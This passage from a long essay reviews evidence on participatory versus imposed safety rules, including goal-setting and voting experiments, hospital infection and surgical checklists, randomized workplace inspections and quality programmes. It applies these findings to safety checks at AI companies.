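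They had several possible explanations to test. In some of Erez's studies, people had set a goal for themselves and then received a much harder one, which they might well have resented. Latham's experimenters had been more encouraging and had told people that they could reach the goal. Latham's experimenters had also given a reason for the goal, while Erez's had assigned goals curtly, with little or no explanation.

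When experimenters gave a reason for an assigned goal, people performed about as well as those who had helped set their goals, but they did worse when experimenters gave no reason. Both researchers' earlier findings were therefore sound. They differed because Erez had compared participation with a bare order, while Latham had compared it with a request that included an explanation.

A compliance team that cannot let every engineer vote on a rule can still explain what the rule is for. For example, a compliance officer who tells engineers to run a test on 500 prompts by Friday could add that the previous model gave dangerous medical advice in about one conversation in 200, and that a sample of 50 would probably have missed it. Adler and Borys included such reasons in their description of enabling rules, and these experiments support that part of their theory. The experiments also cast further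 doubt on the Harwood study, because the groups with a say had received a fuller explanation than the control group.

The experiments do not show that just any explanation will work. Latham's approach combined an explanation with encouragement, and a student in a laboratory has little reason to doubt the experimenter. An engineer who has watched a company ignore its own test results may find the same explanation harder to believe.

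In *Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation* (1994), Latham, Winters and Locke later tested the effects of helping to choose a goal and helping to work out how to reach it separately. They found that helping to choose the goal had no clear effect on performance, but helping to work out the method improved it. People who discussed methods found better ones and became more confident that they could do the task. If this holds for engineers, a company could gain much of the benefit of participation by letting them design the tests, even if someone else decides what counts as a pass.

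### Separating the vote from the voters

In an economics experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006), players could contribute money to a shared fund, or keep it and still benefit from what others gave. A fine too small to make contributing profitable had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose when the players voted for it. A required sign-off that nobody audits is much like that fine, since people are better off ignoring either one.

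Results like this have a selection problem, since groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people. Random assignment to groups does not solve it, because the groups that choose the fine may still differ from those that reject it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), avoided this problem by sometimes ignoring the vote.

The players belonged to groups of four and met in pairs, where each could cooperate or refuse. Refusing paid more whatever the partner did, but two players who cooperated earned more than two who refused. After several rounds, the group voted on whether to fine anyone who refused while their partner cooperated. With the fine, cooperating earned more than refusing if the partner cooperated, but refusing still earned more if the partner refused.

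A computer then determined at random whether the votes would count. If they did, the majority decided whether to introduce the fine. If not, the computer decided at random. Players learned whether they had a fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided this before they continued playing. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare players who had cast the same vote and were under the same rule, but who had received that rule in different ways. They found that the fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it, and that selection did not explain the whole difference.

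An invented example shows how much selection can distort the simple comparison. Half of all players are willing and vote for the fine, and the other half are reluctant and vote against it. When the computer imposes the fine, 80% of willing players and 40% of reluctant ones cooperate. When the group votes for it, the willing players' rate rises to 90% and the reluctant players' rate stays at 40%. On average, three-quarters of the players in groups that pass the fine are willing.

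| Invented case | Share of willing players | Willing players who cooperate | Reluctant players who cooperate | All players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer imposes the fine | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Group votes for the fine | 75% | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Group votes for the fine, corrected for selection | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The simple comparison gives voting an advantage of 17.5 percentage points. The last row weights each type of voter by its share of the whole population, which reduces the advantage to 5 points. The other 12.5 points arise because groups that passed the fine had a larger share of willing players.

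*The Democracy Effect*, a follow-up to the 2010 experiment, uses this kind of weighting and shows that it removes selection effects under certain conditions. The method confirms that voting had an effect of its own in the 2010 data. The follow-up also reports a second experiment, in which voting had no such effect. People in that experiment did a task that took real effort, and one person's pay did not depend on how hard others worked.

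One possible explanation is that a vote gives people information about each other. In the 2010 game, cooperating under the fine made sense only for players who expected their partners to cooperate, and a successful vote suggested that most of the group wanted to cooperate. Two product teams competing for a launch slot would find that information useful, since neither wants to be the only one doing a safety check. It doesn't help someone who works alone for their own pay, and an engineer deciding whether to read a test log carefully is closer to that case.

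Other evidence conflicts with this explanation. *Workplace Democracy in the Lab* (Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, 2014) also used a task that took real effort, and found that groups who voted on how they would be paid worked harder than groups who had no say. The difference remained after controlling for the pay scheme and for workers' ability and gender. But ability and gender don't directly measure which scheme a worker preferred, so controlling for them guards against selection less well than comparing people who voted the same way.

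Even where voting helps, groups can also vote a rule down, and these comparisons leave out that drawback. Suppose that in the invented example half of the groups pass the fine, and that only 20% of players cooperate in the groups that reject it. Average cooperation across all groups is then 48.75%, compared with 60% when the fine is imposed on everyone. The higher cooperation in groups that chose the fine doesn't make up for the low cooperation in groups that rejected it. A company could avoid this by making some check compulsory and letting engineers choose between two or three equally thorough versions.

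### How far the results apply to safety checks

Individual experiments are small, so reviewers have tried to combine them. In *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, Wagner (1994) re-examined the evidence in earlier reviews and concluded that participation improves both performance and satisfaction, but by so little on average that its practical value is doubtful. In earlier work with Gooding, he had found that the link looked much stronger when the same people reported both their participation and its outcomes. People who are content with their jobs may give favourable answers to both questions. An AI company that surveys its engineers about a check they designed should expect the same inflation, and would do better to count the faults the check finds.

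*The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) reviewed experiments on group goals. Across 49 comparisons, groups with goals outperformed those without specific goals by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Whether the group had taken part in setting the goal made no reliable difference. This is consistent with Latham's side of the dispute and suggests that having a clear goal matters more than who set it.

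These reviews offer little support for the idea that engineers will follow a rule much better just because they wrote it. The effect may still be large in particular settings even though the average is small, and the studies combine very different kinds of participation, from a brief discussion to the redesign of a job.

The tasks in the experiments were also much simpler than testing an AI model. The goal and voting experiments were brief, so they can't show whether, after a year of deadlines, people would still follow a rule they had chosen. The cleaners' case gives reason to doubt it, since their plans raised attendance but most did not last the year.

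Almost no participants in these studies needed expert knowledge to choose a good rule. Comparing people under identical rules is the best way to isolate the effect of ownership, but it deliberately leaves out any benefit from engineers writing better rules than compliance staff. The experiments may therefore underestimate the benefit of having engineers redesign a check. They could equally overestimate it, because participants rarely had a more profitable task competing for their time, and a weak rule would not have put strangers at risk.

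Rare, serious harm is the hardest outcome to study in this way. Output, attendance and cooperation can be observed within days, so a small experiment can detect a difference in them. But suppose one launch in 50 contains a serious fault, and researchers split 200 launches equally between a chosen check and an imposed one. Each check would have about two faults to find. Even if one check caught 80% of serious faults and the other 40%, they would catch an average of 1.6 and 0.8 faults, too close to tell the checks apart. To give each check 40 faults to find, the researchers would need 4,000 launches, or they would have to plant the faults themselves.

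## Hospital checklists and workplace inspections: voluntary and compulsory programmes compared

Hospitals and factories can provide the large samples that laboratory experiments and single AI companies lack. Over the past two decades, researchers have counted infections, deaths and injuries in programmes that introduced similar safety tools in different ways. Some hospitals volunteered to use a checklist, while others had little choice. Some employers in California had a safety inspection only because the state picked them at random.

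### Infections in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often give drugs and fluids through a central line, a narrow tube that runs through a large vein to near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through the line. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report that these infections may cause up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. In the Michigan programme they tested, staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings when inserting the line, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Units kept the supplies together on a cart and used a checklist, and staff stopped a colleague who missed a step, except in an emergency.

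The study covered 103 units, and the programme reached 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After allowing for differences between hospitals, they estimated a reduction of 66%. Infection-control staff from outside the units counted the infections, which made it harder for a unit to under-report its own.

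The study measured the protective effect directly, but Pronovost and colleagues lacked the resources to watch doctors insert lines, so they could not say how often anyone followed the five procedures.

The study also had no comparison group, so a general decline in infections across the country could have produced part of the fall. Pronovost and colleagues could not assign units at random because all the teams wanted to take part and to choose their own starting dates. Forty units began so promptly that nobody recorded their earlier infection rates. The 53 units with continuous records improved even more, so leaving out those forty does not weaken the result.

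*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes the programme as a federally funded collaboration between a research group at Johns Hopkins University, the state hospital association and the hospitals. The project's leaders reviewed the evidence and selected the procedures. Intensive care staff did not design the programme, although people sometimes call it a grassroots effort. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and each team had to submit infection figures every month. According to *Optimising the Community-Based Approach to Healthcare Improvement*, teams could choose the order in which they introduced the parts of the programme and adapt details such as the layout of forms. The closest equivalent in an AI company would be a check that respected outside specialists write and teams agree to use.

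The programme was voluntary for hospitals but not for everyone who worked in them. Once a hospital had joined, its junior doctors had to wash their hands. Forty units signed up at first, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that once enough others had followed, staying out may no longer have been a real option for most hospitals.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues attribute the programme's success largely to the community it created. Staff joined weekly coaching calls at the start and met every six months at workshops of up to 500 people. They compared results and heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. The leaders worked in intensive care themselves and told each team that it knew best what would work locally. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers assembled it afterwards, two of the five had helped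 run the programme, and no independent observer had been in the units at the time.

### The English attempt to repeat it

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran a version of the Michigan programme, called *Matching Michigan*, in more than 200 intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. In adult units, the average rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days when the first group joined to 1.48 at the end, very close to Michigan's final figure.

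Unlike the Michigan study, the English evaluation had a way to detect a general decline. Units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a rough comparison:

effect of the programme = change in units that have joined − change in units still waiting

The two changes were about equal. Each new group entered the programme with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not address, fell at the same pace. Without the waiting groups for comparison, the programme would have appeared to cause the whole 60% reduction. The comparison may instead understate the programme's effect, because units that were waiting had heard about the programme and could start early.

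In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) studied 19 English units while the programme was running. They observed staff for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 of them. Of the 17 units in the programme, staff in one said it had transformed their care, staff in five said it had strengthened existing efforts, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit. These groups reflect what staff attributed to the programme, not how well they controlled infection. Staff in all 19 units, including the two that had not joined, widely used the recommended procedures.

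Many staff felt that the government had imposed the programme, even though hospitals had formally been invited to join. One consultant, a senior hospital doctor, said it "was dumped on top of us from above". The health department had already made nearly the same procedures official policy in 2007, alongside infection targets that staff considered harsh. Another consultant saw little new in the programme apart from wearing a hat. In one unit, someone crossed out the title on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

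A senior intensive care doctor and a senior nurse led the English programme, but their leadership did not overcome suspicion towards a government agency. An AI company that appoints a well-liked engineer to run its compliance programme may have the same difficulty if earlier programmes have left engineers distrustful.

The resentment does not prove that imposition caused the disappointing result. English units started with half of Michigan's infection rate and so had less room to improve. They also had only two training events instead of the regular workshops, and the organisers dropped the telephone conferences because so few people attended. Dixon-Woods and colleagues note that in a trial elsewhere that assigned hospitals at random, those using the Michigan programme did improve faster than the general trend.

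The one unit that was transformed had the same government programme as the others. Its staff had believed their infection rate was acceptable until they measured it and found it was high. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses, followed the checklist himself, and had a nurse watch him and interrupt if he made a mistake. The unit's reported infections fell to zero. Staff described the programme as the first the unit had owned, although none of them had written it. In this case, ownership depended on how senior colleagues introduced the rules and whether they obeyed them.

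Compulsion also helped some local advocates. In the five units where the programme strengthened existing work, leaders used its national status to get resources and persuade reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One senior nurse called it "merely a hook" for changes her unit already wanted. Engineers who have argued for a test without success could use a new legal duty in the same way.

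Measurement did not always help. Some units with high infection rates dismissed the figures as bad data, while others with unreliable counts took their low rates as proof that nothing needed to change. Where executives only sent emails asking for missing numbers, staff came to see the programme as an audit and went back to filling in forms as a formality. Quality programmes in factories also often become extra paperwork.

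Staff followed the procedures on the checklist more often than they used the checklist. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that someone should complete it while the doctor was inserting the line, and only two units consistently did so. Yet hygiene during insertions was mostly very good, so a record of checklist use would have made these units look worse than they were. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited each unit for a limited time and did not formally audit its practices, and one of the researchers had been the programme's senior clinical lead.

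### One surgical checklist, three results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Atul Gawande, the surgeon whose research group helped to develop it, explains that the operating team pauses to discuss them before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and Canada. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

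Those percentages correspond to about 56 deaths before and 32 after. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Britain's National Health Service nevertheless began a national programme within weeks of publication.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures.

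South Carolina tried a voluntary programme, with training and support for hospitals that wanted to use the checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-Based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, compared the 14 hospitals that completed it with the state's other 44.

| Where | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after | Comparison group |
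|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | Took part in a WHO study | 1.5% | 0.8% | None |
| Ontario | Government required public reporting of use | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |
| South Carolina | Volunteered and completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | Other hospitals: 3.50% before, 3.71% after |

In Ontario, where the government required the checklist, deaths fell slightly, but the fall could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. In South Carolina, where hospitals chose whether to take part, the death rate fell by 0.54 percentage points in the hospitals that completed the programme and rose by 0.21 points in the rest, a difference of 0.75 points. These results might suggest that the checklist saves lives only when hospitals choose to use it, but they don't prove it.

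But the Ontario result does not rule out a real benefit. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Six in ten procedures were on patients who did not stay in hospital, and about a fifth were eye operations, so most patients were already at low risk. The study also covered each hospital only within six months of adoption, while the South Carolina figures run from 2010 to 2013. If a team needed a year to learn to use the pauses well, only the South Carolina figures could show the improvement.

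Another possibility is that many Ontario teams did not really carry out the checklist. The government required hospitals to report how often they used it, and almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. The lowest figure among them was 91.6%. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist repeated his doubt in the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Even if the figures were accurate, they date from well over a year after the period in which Urbach and colleagues counted deaths, so they cannot show what teams were doing then.

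Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm mattered. They compared hospitals that adopted a checklist early, which were probably keener on it, with those that waited until the reporting rule was about to take effect. The two groups had similar results. This counts against the idea that a lack of willingness explains the results, although early adoption is a crude sign of enthusiasm, and a hospital's management may be keen when its surgeons are not.

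They found no substantial difference between types of checklist either. Most hospitals used one from the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, while nine had written customised versions. A large benefit from local authorship might have shown up in those nine hospitals, but nine are too few to rule out a modest advantage. Nobody recorded whether the surgeons and nurses who had to use the customised lists had helped write them.

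### Why volunteers differ

The 14 South Carolina hospitals volunteered for the programme and completed it, which required staff time, stable management and surgeons willing to cooperate. A hospital with those advantages is likely to be improving in other ways, perhaps by hiring more nurses or updating its infection control. Struggling hospitals are more likely to decline to join or to drop out, and their results then count towards the comparison group.

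Haynes and colleagues checked for this by looking at earlier years, when deaths had followed similar trends in both groups. A long-standing difference between the hospitals is therefore a less likely explanation. The results could still reflect another change at about the same time, such as a new chief executive who both enrolled the hospital in the programme and reorganised its operating theatres.

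Ontario's results show how much the choice of hospitals can affect a study's findings. After hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell significantly in six and rose significantly in three. With 101 hospitals and the usual statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about two or three significant changes in each direction. A report on only the six would have made the checklist look very successful, and their staff could have sincerely explained why it worked. Voluntary programmes can produce a similar bias without deliberate selection, because hospitals where a checklist seems to be working have more reason to complete the programme.

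South Carolina's voluntary programme also came with more support than a reporting rule provides. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals offered some education or other special measure when they introduced the checklist, but the reported data do not show how thorough these measures were. Urbach and colleagues point out that other studies matched the original eight-hospital results only when they included team training or a larger safety system. Either a voluntary or a compulsory programme could include such training or omit it. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that received the same training under both arrangements to separate the effect of choice from the effect of support.

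### Inspections chosen by lottery

The strongest evidence that an imposed safety measure can work comes from outside medicine. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

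Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 16%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close. The study could have missed small losses, but its results contradict the claim that inspections seriously harm businesses.

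This design is much stronger than the checklist comparisons because neither employers nor inspectors decided who would be inspected. Well-run firms could not volunteer, nor could reluctant ones opt out, so the inspected and uninspected groups should have had similar managers, equipment and attitudes to safety. Any general fall in injuries across California would have affected both groups. Chance can still make the groups differ, but the margin of uncertainty allows for that.

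Inspected employers might also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, which would make the inspections look more effective than they were. However, workers would find it easiest to leave out minor injuries, which cost little. Costs fell more than injuries did, which suggests that concealment was not the main reason for the result.

The same safety laws applied to both groups before and after the lottery, but the groups differed in whether an inspector who could issue fines came to check. The experiment therefore measured the effect of enforcing rules rather than writing them, and it supports the earlier argument that a required signature achieves little unless someone inspects the work behind it. It may understate the benefit of having an inspectorate, because employers in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come.

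The inspection study did not include any workplaces where employees designed their own safety measures, so it can't show whether inspection works better than an employee-led programme. It also doesn't conflict with the English study, since outside inspections can reduce injuries even where people resent them, and a programme that staff welcome can fail to change the existing trend in infection rates.

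### How far this applies to AI companies

A typical Michigan unit had around 150 catheter-days a month. At the average starting rate of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would have had roughly one infection a month, so staff could see within a year whether their efforts were working. Pronovost and colleagues credited a federally funded reporting system and trained infection-control staff for making this possible, and noted that most other patient-safety problems had nothing similar. England had no such system, and units varied considerably in how they counted infections. In 2011 specialists formed a group to create a national system, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

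The gravest AI harms, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, are too rare to count in this way. Suppose that a company has had 60 launches without a serious incident. If the chance of an incident at each launch is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

The probability of such a record is still 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the record is reasonably consistent with a true risk of almost one serious incident in every 20 launches. Executives who take it as proof that their checks work would be repeating the mistake of the English units that trusted their low infection figures, and with far less data.

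AI companies also know less than hospitals about which precautions work. The hospitals already knew that clean hands and chlorhexidine prevent infections, so they mainly had to get people to use them. Dangerous-capability tests have no comparable track record, so using them more often is weaker evidence of safety. The same is true of AI checklists that developers design with the people who will use them.

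Before-and-after comparisons would also be weaker at AI companies. The human body did not change while Michigan introduced its checklist, but an AI company may release a new model, change its users' access and add a safety check in the same month, and any of the three could explain a later fall in incidents. The company could learn more by introducing the check in some product teams earlier than in others, as the English programme did, and choosing the order at random.

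Random inspection is easier for AI companies to copy. A company could randomly select a quarter of its launches, have an independent team repeat their safety tests, and then compare later faults in the inspected teams' work with those in other teams' work. The faults would need to be fairly common, such as leaks of private data or harmful answers to ordinary users, and people outside the product teams would need to count them. A regulator could do the same across companies, but because so few companies develop advanced models, it would have to sample individual launches rather than companies.

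A fall in these common faults would not prove that the rare ones had become less likely. Hospital staff counted the harm they wanted to prevent, while an AI company would be using privacy leaks to infer something about the risk of weapons or cyberattacks. AI auditors would also have a harder job than California's safety inspectors, who can recognise an unguarded machine when they see one. If a company's test cannot detect a danger, an auditor who repeats the test will get the same reassuring result.

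## What happened to quality programmes run as add-ons

During the 1980s and 1990s, manufacturers tried to improve their products by changing how their staff worked. Many did this through add-on programmes, which ran alongside the main work and had their own meetings, forms or staff. The ideas came from the shop floor in some programmes and from headquarters in others. Researchers followed several programmes long enough to see which survived.

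### Quality circles

A quality circle is a group of employees, usually 6 to 12, who meet regularly to solve problems in their own work area. *Quality Circles After the Fad* (Lawler and Mohrman, 1985) cites a 1982 New York Stock Exchange study in which 44% of American companies with more than 500 employees had circles. Nearly three-quarters of these programmes had begun after 1980. American companies were losing customers to Japanese makers of cars, steel and electronics, and the press partly credited circles for Japan's success.

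Circles also required little of managers. A company could buy a training package at a fixed price, start with a few groups of volunteers, and close them if they became troublesome. Members chose problems and worked out solutions but could not put them into effect. Lawler and Mohrman write that circles were "something the top told the middle to do to the bottom" in companies where the chief executive had ordered them after seeing a television programme about them.

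Edward Lawler and Susan Mohrman found that quality circles in many organisations declined in much the same way. The first months usually went well, because people liked being asked for ideas and soon found something to fix. The trouble started when a circle had to present its solution to middle managers, most of whom had no part in the programme and little experience of taking ideas from subordinates. Some managers rejected the proposals and others did nothing. In a few companies, executives ordered managers to accept every early suggestion, which made them more hostile to later ones.

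Even approved proposals were often never carried out, because someone in engineering or maintenance had to put aside their normal work to do it, while the credit went to the people who had thought of the idea. In circles that overcame this problem, colleagues resented the members' time away from work, and members began to ask for a share of the savings, which often turned out smaller than managers had estimated. Groups that had solved the easy problems lacked the training or authority to tackle harder ones. In the end many met mainly because the members enjoyed it, and managers cut the circles' budgets.

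Lawler and Mohrman contrast these circles with groups under the Scanlon Plan, in which employees share the gains from better performance. Those groups often had a small budget and could make changes that affected only their own area. They passed larger problems to a higher committee. The contrast suggests that authority and pay matter, but Lawler and Mohrman give no survival rates for either kind of group.

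*Quality Circles in the UK* (Hill, 1986) followed programmes over time and found that 40% were definitely still running, generally where senior managers were committed and there had been no major redundancies. The others had ended mainly because of site closures, job cuts or a lack of senior support. The 40% understates how well circles worked, because a site closure doesn't show that the method failed. *Factors Which Influence the Success of Quality Circle Programmes* (1985), which draws on four British surveys, suggests that some circles may also have ended because they had done all they usefully could.

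Lawler and Mohrman recommend temporary circles for jobs such as introducing new machinery. They found only one company that had tried to turn its circles into something permanent. It had made every existing work group a circle, so there were no outsiders to resent the members. When the groups ran out of problems, managers kept the weekly meetings as an ordinary part of running the plant and used them to set goals and review results.

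### Total quality management

Total quality management, or TQM, was more ambitious. It combined statistical methods for tracing defects to their causes with advice on how to run a whole company. In *Total Quality Management*, Hackman and Wageman (1995) examined the writings of TQM's founders, W. Edwards Deming, Joseph Juran and Kaoru Ishikawa, to judge how coherent the ideas were and whether they would last. They found gaps in knowledge of how TQM worked in practice and what it achieved.

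Zbaracki's *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (1998) used interviews, documents and observation to compare what five organisations did under the name of TQM with how they talked about it. He concluded that outside pressures can distort the technical methods. According to *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, legitimacy drove decisions in his account, and looking good could come at the expense of performing well. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but TQM began with statistical tools that can find real defects.

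*Why Total Quality Management Programs Do Not Persist* (2003) attributes the failure of top-down programmes to the gap between talk and practice. It finds that the size of this gap depends on the quality of management in each unit, so a company-wide adoption figure would not show differences between units.

Companies that took TQM seriously seem to have gained from it. *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance* (Easton and Jarrell, 1998) studied 108 firms that began TQM between 1981 and 1991, and compared each with an estimate of how it would have done without it. Accounting results and stock returns both improved, especially in firms with more advanced systems. *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* found that winners of quality awards did better than similar firms over ten years on measures based on operating income.

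Neither study estimates what a typical company gained by announcing a programme. Award winners are companies whose programmes impressed the judges. According to Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?*, Easton and Jarrell also used a demanding definition, counting a management system as TQM only if it addressed most of what the judges of the Baldrige Award, America's national quality prize, look for. Well-run firms may be better both at installing such a system and at making money, which could explain part of the results.

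TQM nevertheless went out of fashion. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why companies abandon methods that work. It cites research showing that fewer than 10% of the largest American companies (the Fortune 1000) had well-developed programmes. In a survey of business tools, TQM fell from third most commonly used in 1993 to fourteenth in 1999.

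### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen case studies to describe what they call the *capability trap*. When a team misses a target, managers press for more output, and people take fewer breaks and work longer hours. Once they can't work any longer, they spend less time on maintenance, training and tracing the causes of faults. Output rises immediately, because a neglected machine or piece of software usually keeps working for a while. Later, defects and breakdowns multiply, repairs take up more of the week, and the team misses its target again, so managers press harder.

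In an invented example, a team has 100 hours a week. It spends 70 on launch work, 20 on repairing recurring faults in its tools and tests, and 10 on removing the causes of those faults, which is just enough to stop repairs from growing. Whenever the team does less than this, repairs grow the following month:

next month's weekly repairs = this month's + 0.5 × (10 − weekly hours of improvement)

The team's manager then asks for 75 hours of launch work a week.

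| Invented case | Repairs | Improvement | Launch work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Month 1 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Month 2 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Month 3 | 26.25 | 0 | 73.75 |
| Month 4 | 31.25 | 0 | 68.75 |

The request seems to work for three months. In the fourth, the team does less launch work than it did before the request, and by the end of the sixth it has done less in total than if the manager had asked for nothing. In month 4, the team would have to cut launch work to 58.75 hours just to stop repairs from growing further. If a compliance team introduced a new check at this point, it would probably get signatures but little actual checking.

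The model of rewarded and unrewarded tasks explains why an engineer neglects a check this week. In the capability trap, that neglect also leaves less time for checking later, even if the rewards stay the same.

Managers often draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more productive hours per person each week and pressures staff to work them. Staff gain two of those hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three, and concludes that the staff had been slacking.

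Under an add-on quality programme, staff have good reason to hide their short cuts, and managers who discover the short cuts monitor staff more closely. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped someone else's would be discovered first. Another company appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow its new development process. Such a manager sees a skipped check as indiscipline, whether the engineer was careless or had no time to do it.

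Promotion can make the trap permanent. Companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the people who perform them. One project leader who had delivered programmes in difficult circumstances said, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." Once promoted, these people decide how much time others may spend on prevention.

### Two programmes under one executive

The best comparison comes from the electronic components division of an American carmaker, where the same executive led two programmes. Repenning and Sterman (2002) draw on 64 interviews about them in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*.

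The first programme aimed to make products faster. The executive found that one product spent 18 days in the factory, but workers or machines were adding something to it for only 0.5% of that time. A four-person group at headquarters then required every plant to calculate the same percentage, which meant staff had to walk through the plant and ask at each step whether the work added anything. Average production time fell from about 15 days in 1988 to less than one day in 1995. Quality improved, and the division needed so much less space for half-finished goods that it could cancel two of five planned facilities.

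Headquarters had imposed the measure, but it helped staff find waste they could remove, and the first plant to try it halved its production time within a year.

The executive, now in charge of the whole division, next set up a task force to improve how engineers designed products. The new process was mandatory and was meant to raise output by 50% in two years. Engineers had to document their designs for reuse, keep plans in project-management software and pass a formal review after each phase. "None of our old tasks went away," one engineer said. Some people's workload could have doubled. "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch," another explained.

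Engineers on the pilot projects abandoned much of the process to meet their deadlines. Senior managers blamed a lack of discipline. The executive rated the programme a 50% success, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their job. Yet the engineers generally approved of the process, and one hoped to work some day on a project that followed it. Engineers who like a safety check may also abandon it to meet deadlines, so asking whether they approve of it would not show whether they have time to do it.

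Repenning and Sterman chose these programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, so we can't tell from them how often either result occurs. The programmes also differed in how soon people could see results. Improvements to a machine may show within months, while the benefits of a better design process can take years to appear. The design programme might have failed because of that delay even if engineers had been given more time. The benefits of many AI safety checks are also slow to appear.

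### Getting out of the trap

In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available for use some 10–15% less. Repenning and Sterman describe how a manager named Winston Ledet and his team turned a computer model of the problem into a role-playing game. A mechanic playing the plant manager might end up cutting maintenance to save money and then see breakdowns increase. About 1,200 people had played the game by the end of 1992.

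In the plants that adopted the programme, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% each time cumulative operating experience doubled, compared with 5% in 23 similar plants that did not. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the plants that adopted it and rose by 7% in the others. Better-managed plants may have joined sooner, which would exaggerate the programme's apparent effect. Company-wide job cuts later took people away from the programme and limited its expansion.

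Staff started the programme at BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and did not cancel the programme. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their previous level.

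One team at Lima stopped the wasteful burning of butane in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but had not acted because they believed they had neither the time nor the power to change anything.

The Lima figures come largely from the refinery's own staff, and the count of pump failures starts three years before the programme. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave those who stayed a strong reason to improve it. Another company bought it in 1998.

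### Improvement as part of the job

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, when it was one of the company's worst for productivity, quality and labour relations. The plant reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota. NUMMI rehired almost all the laid-off workers who applied, so a completely new workforce can't explain the change. However, two years without the plant may have made people more willing to cooperate.

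Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992) describes how NUMMI's workers wrote and revised strict procedures within a production system that management had brought from Toyota. A quality circle had to persuade someone outside the group to adopt its idea, whereas a NUMMI team that found a better method could change the written standard for its own job. People worked from that standard every day, so an improvement did not depend on someone acting on a separate report.

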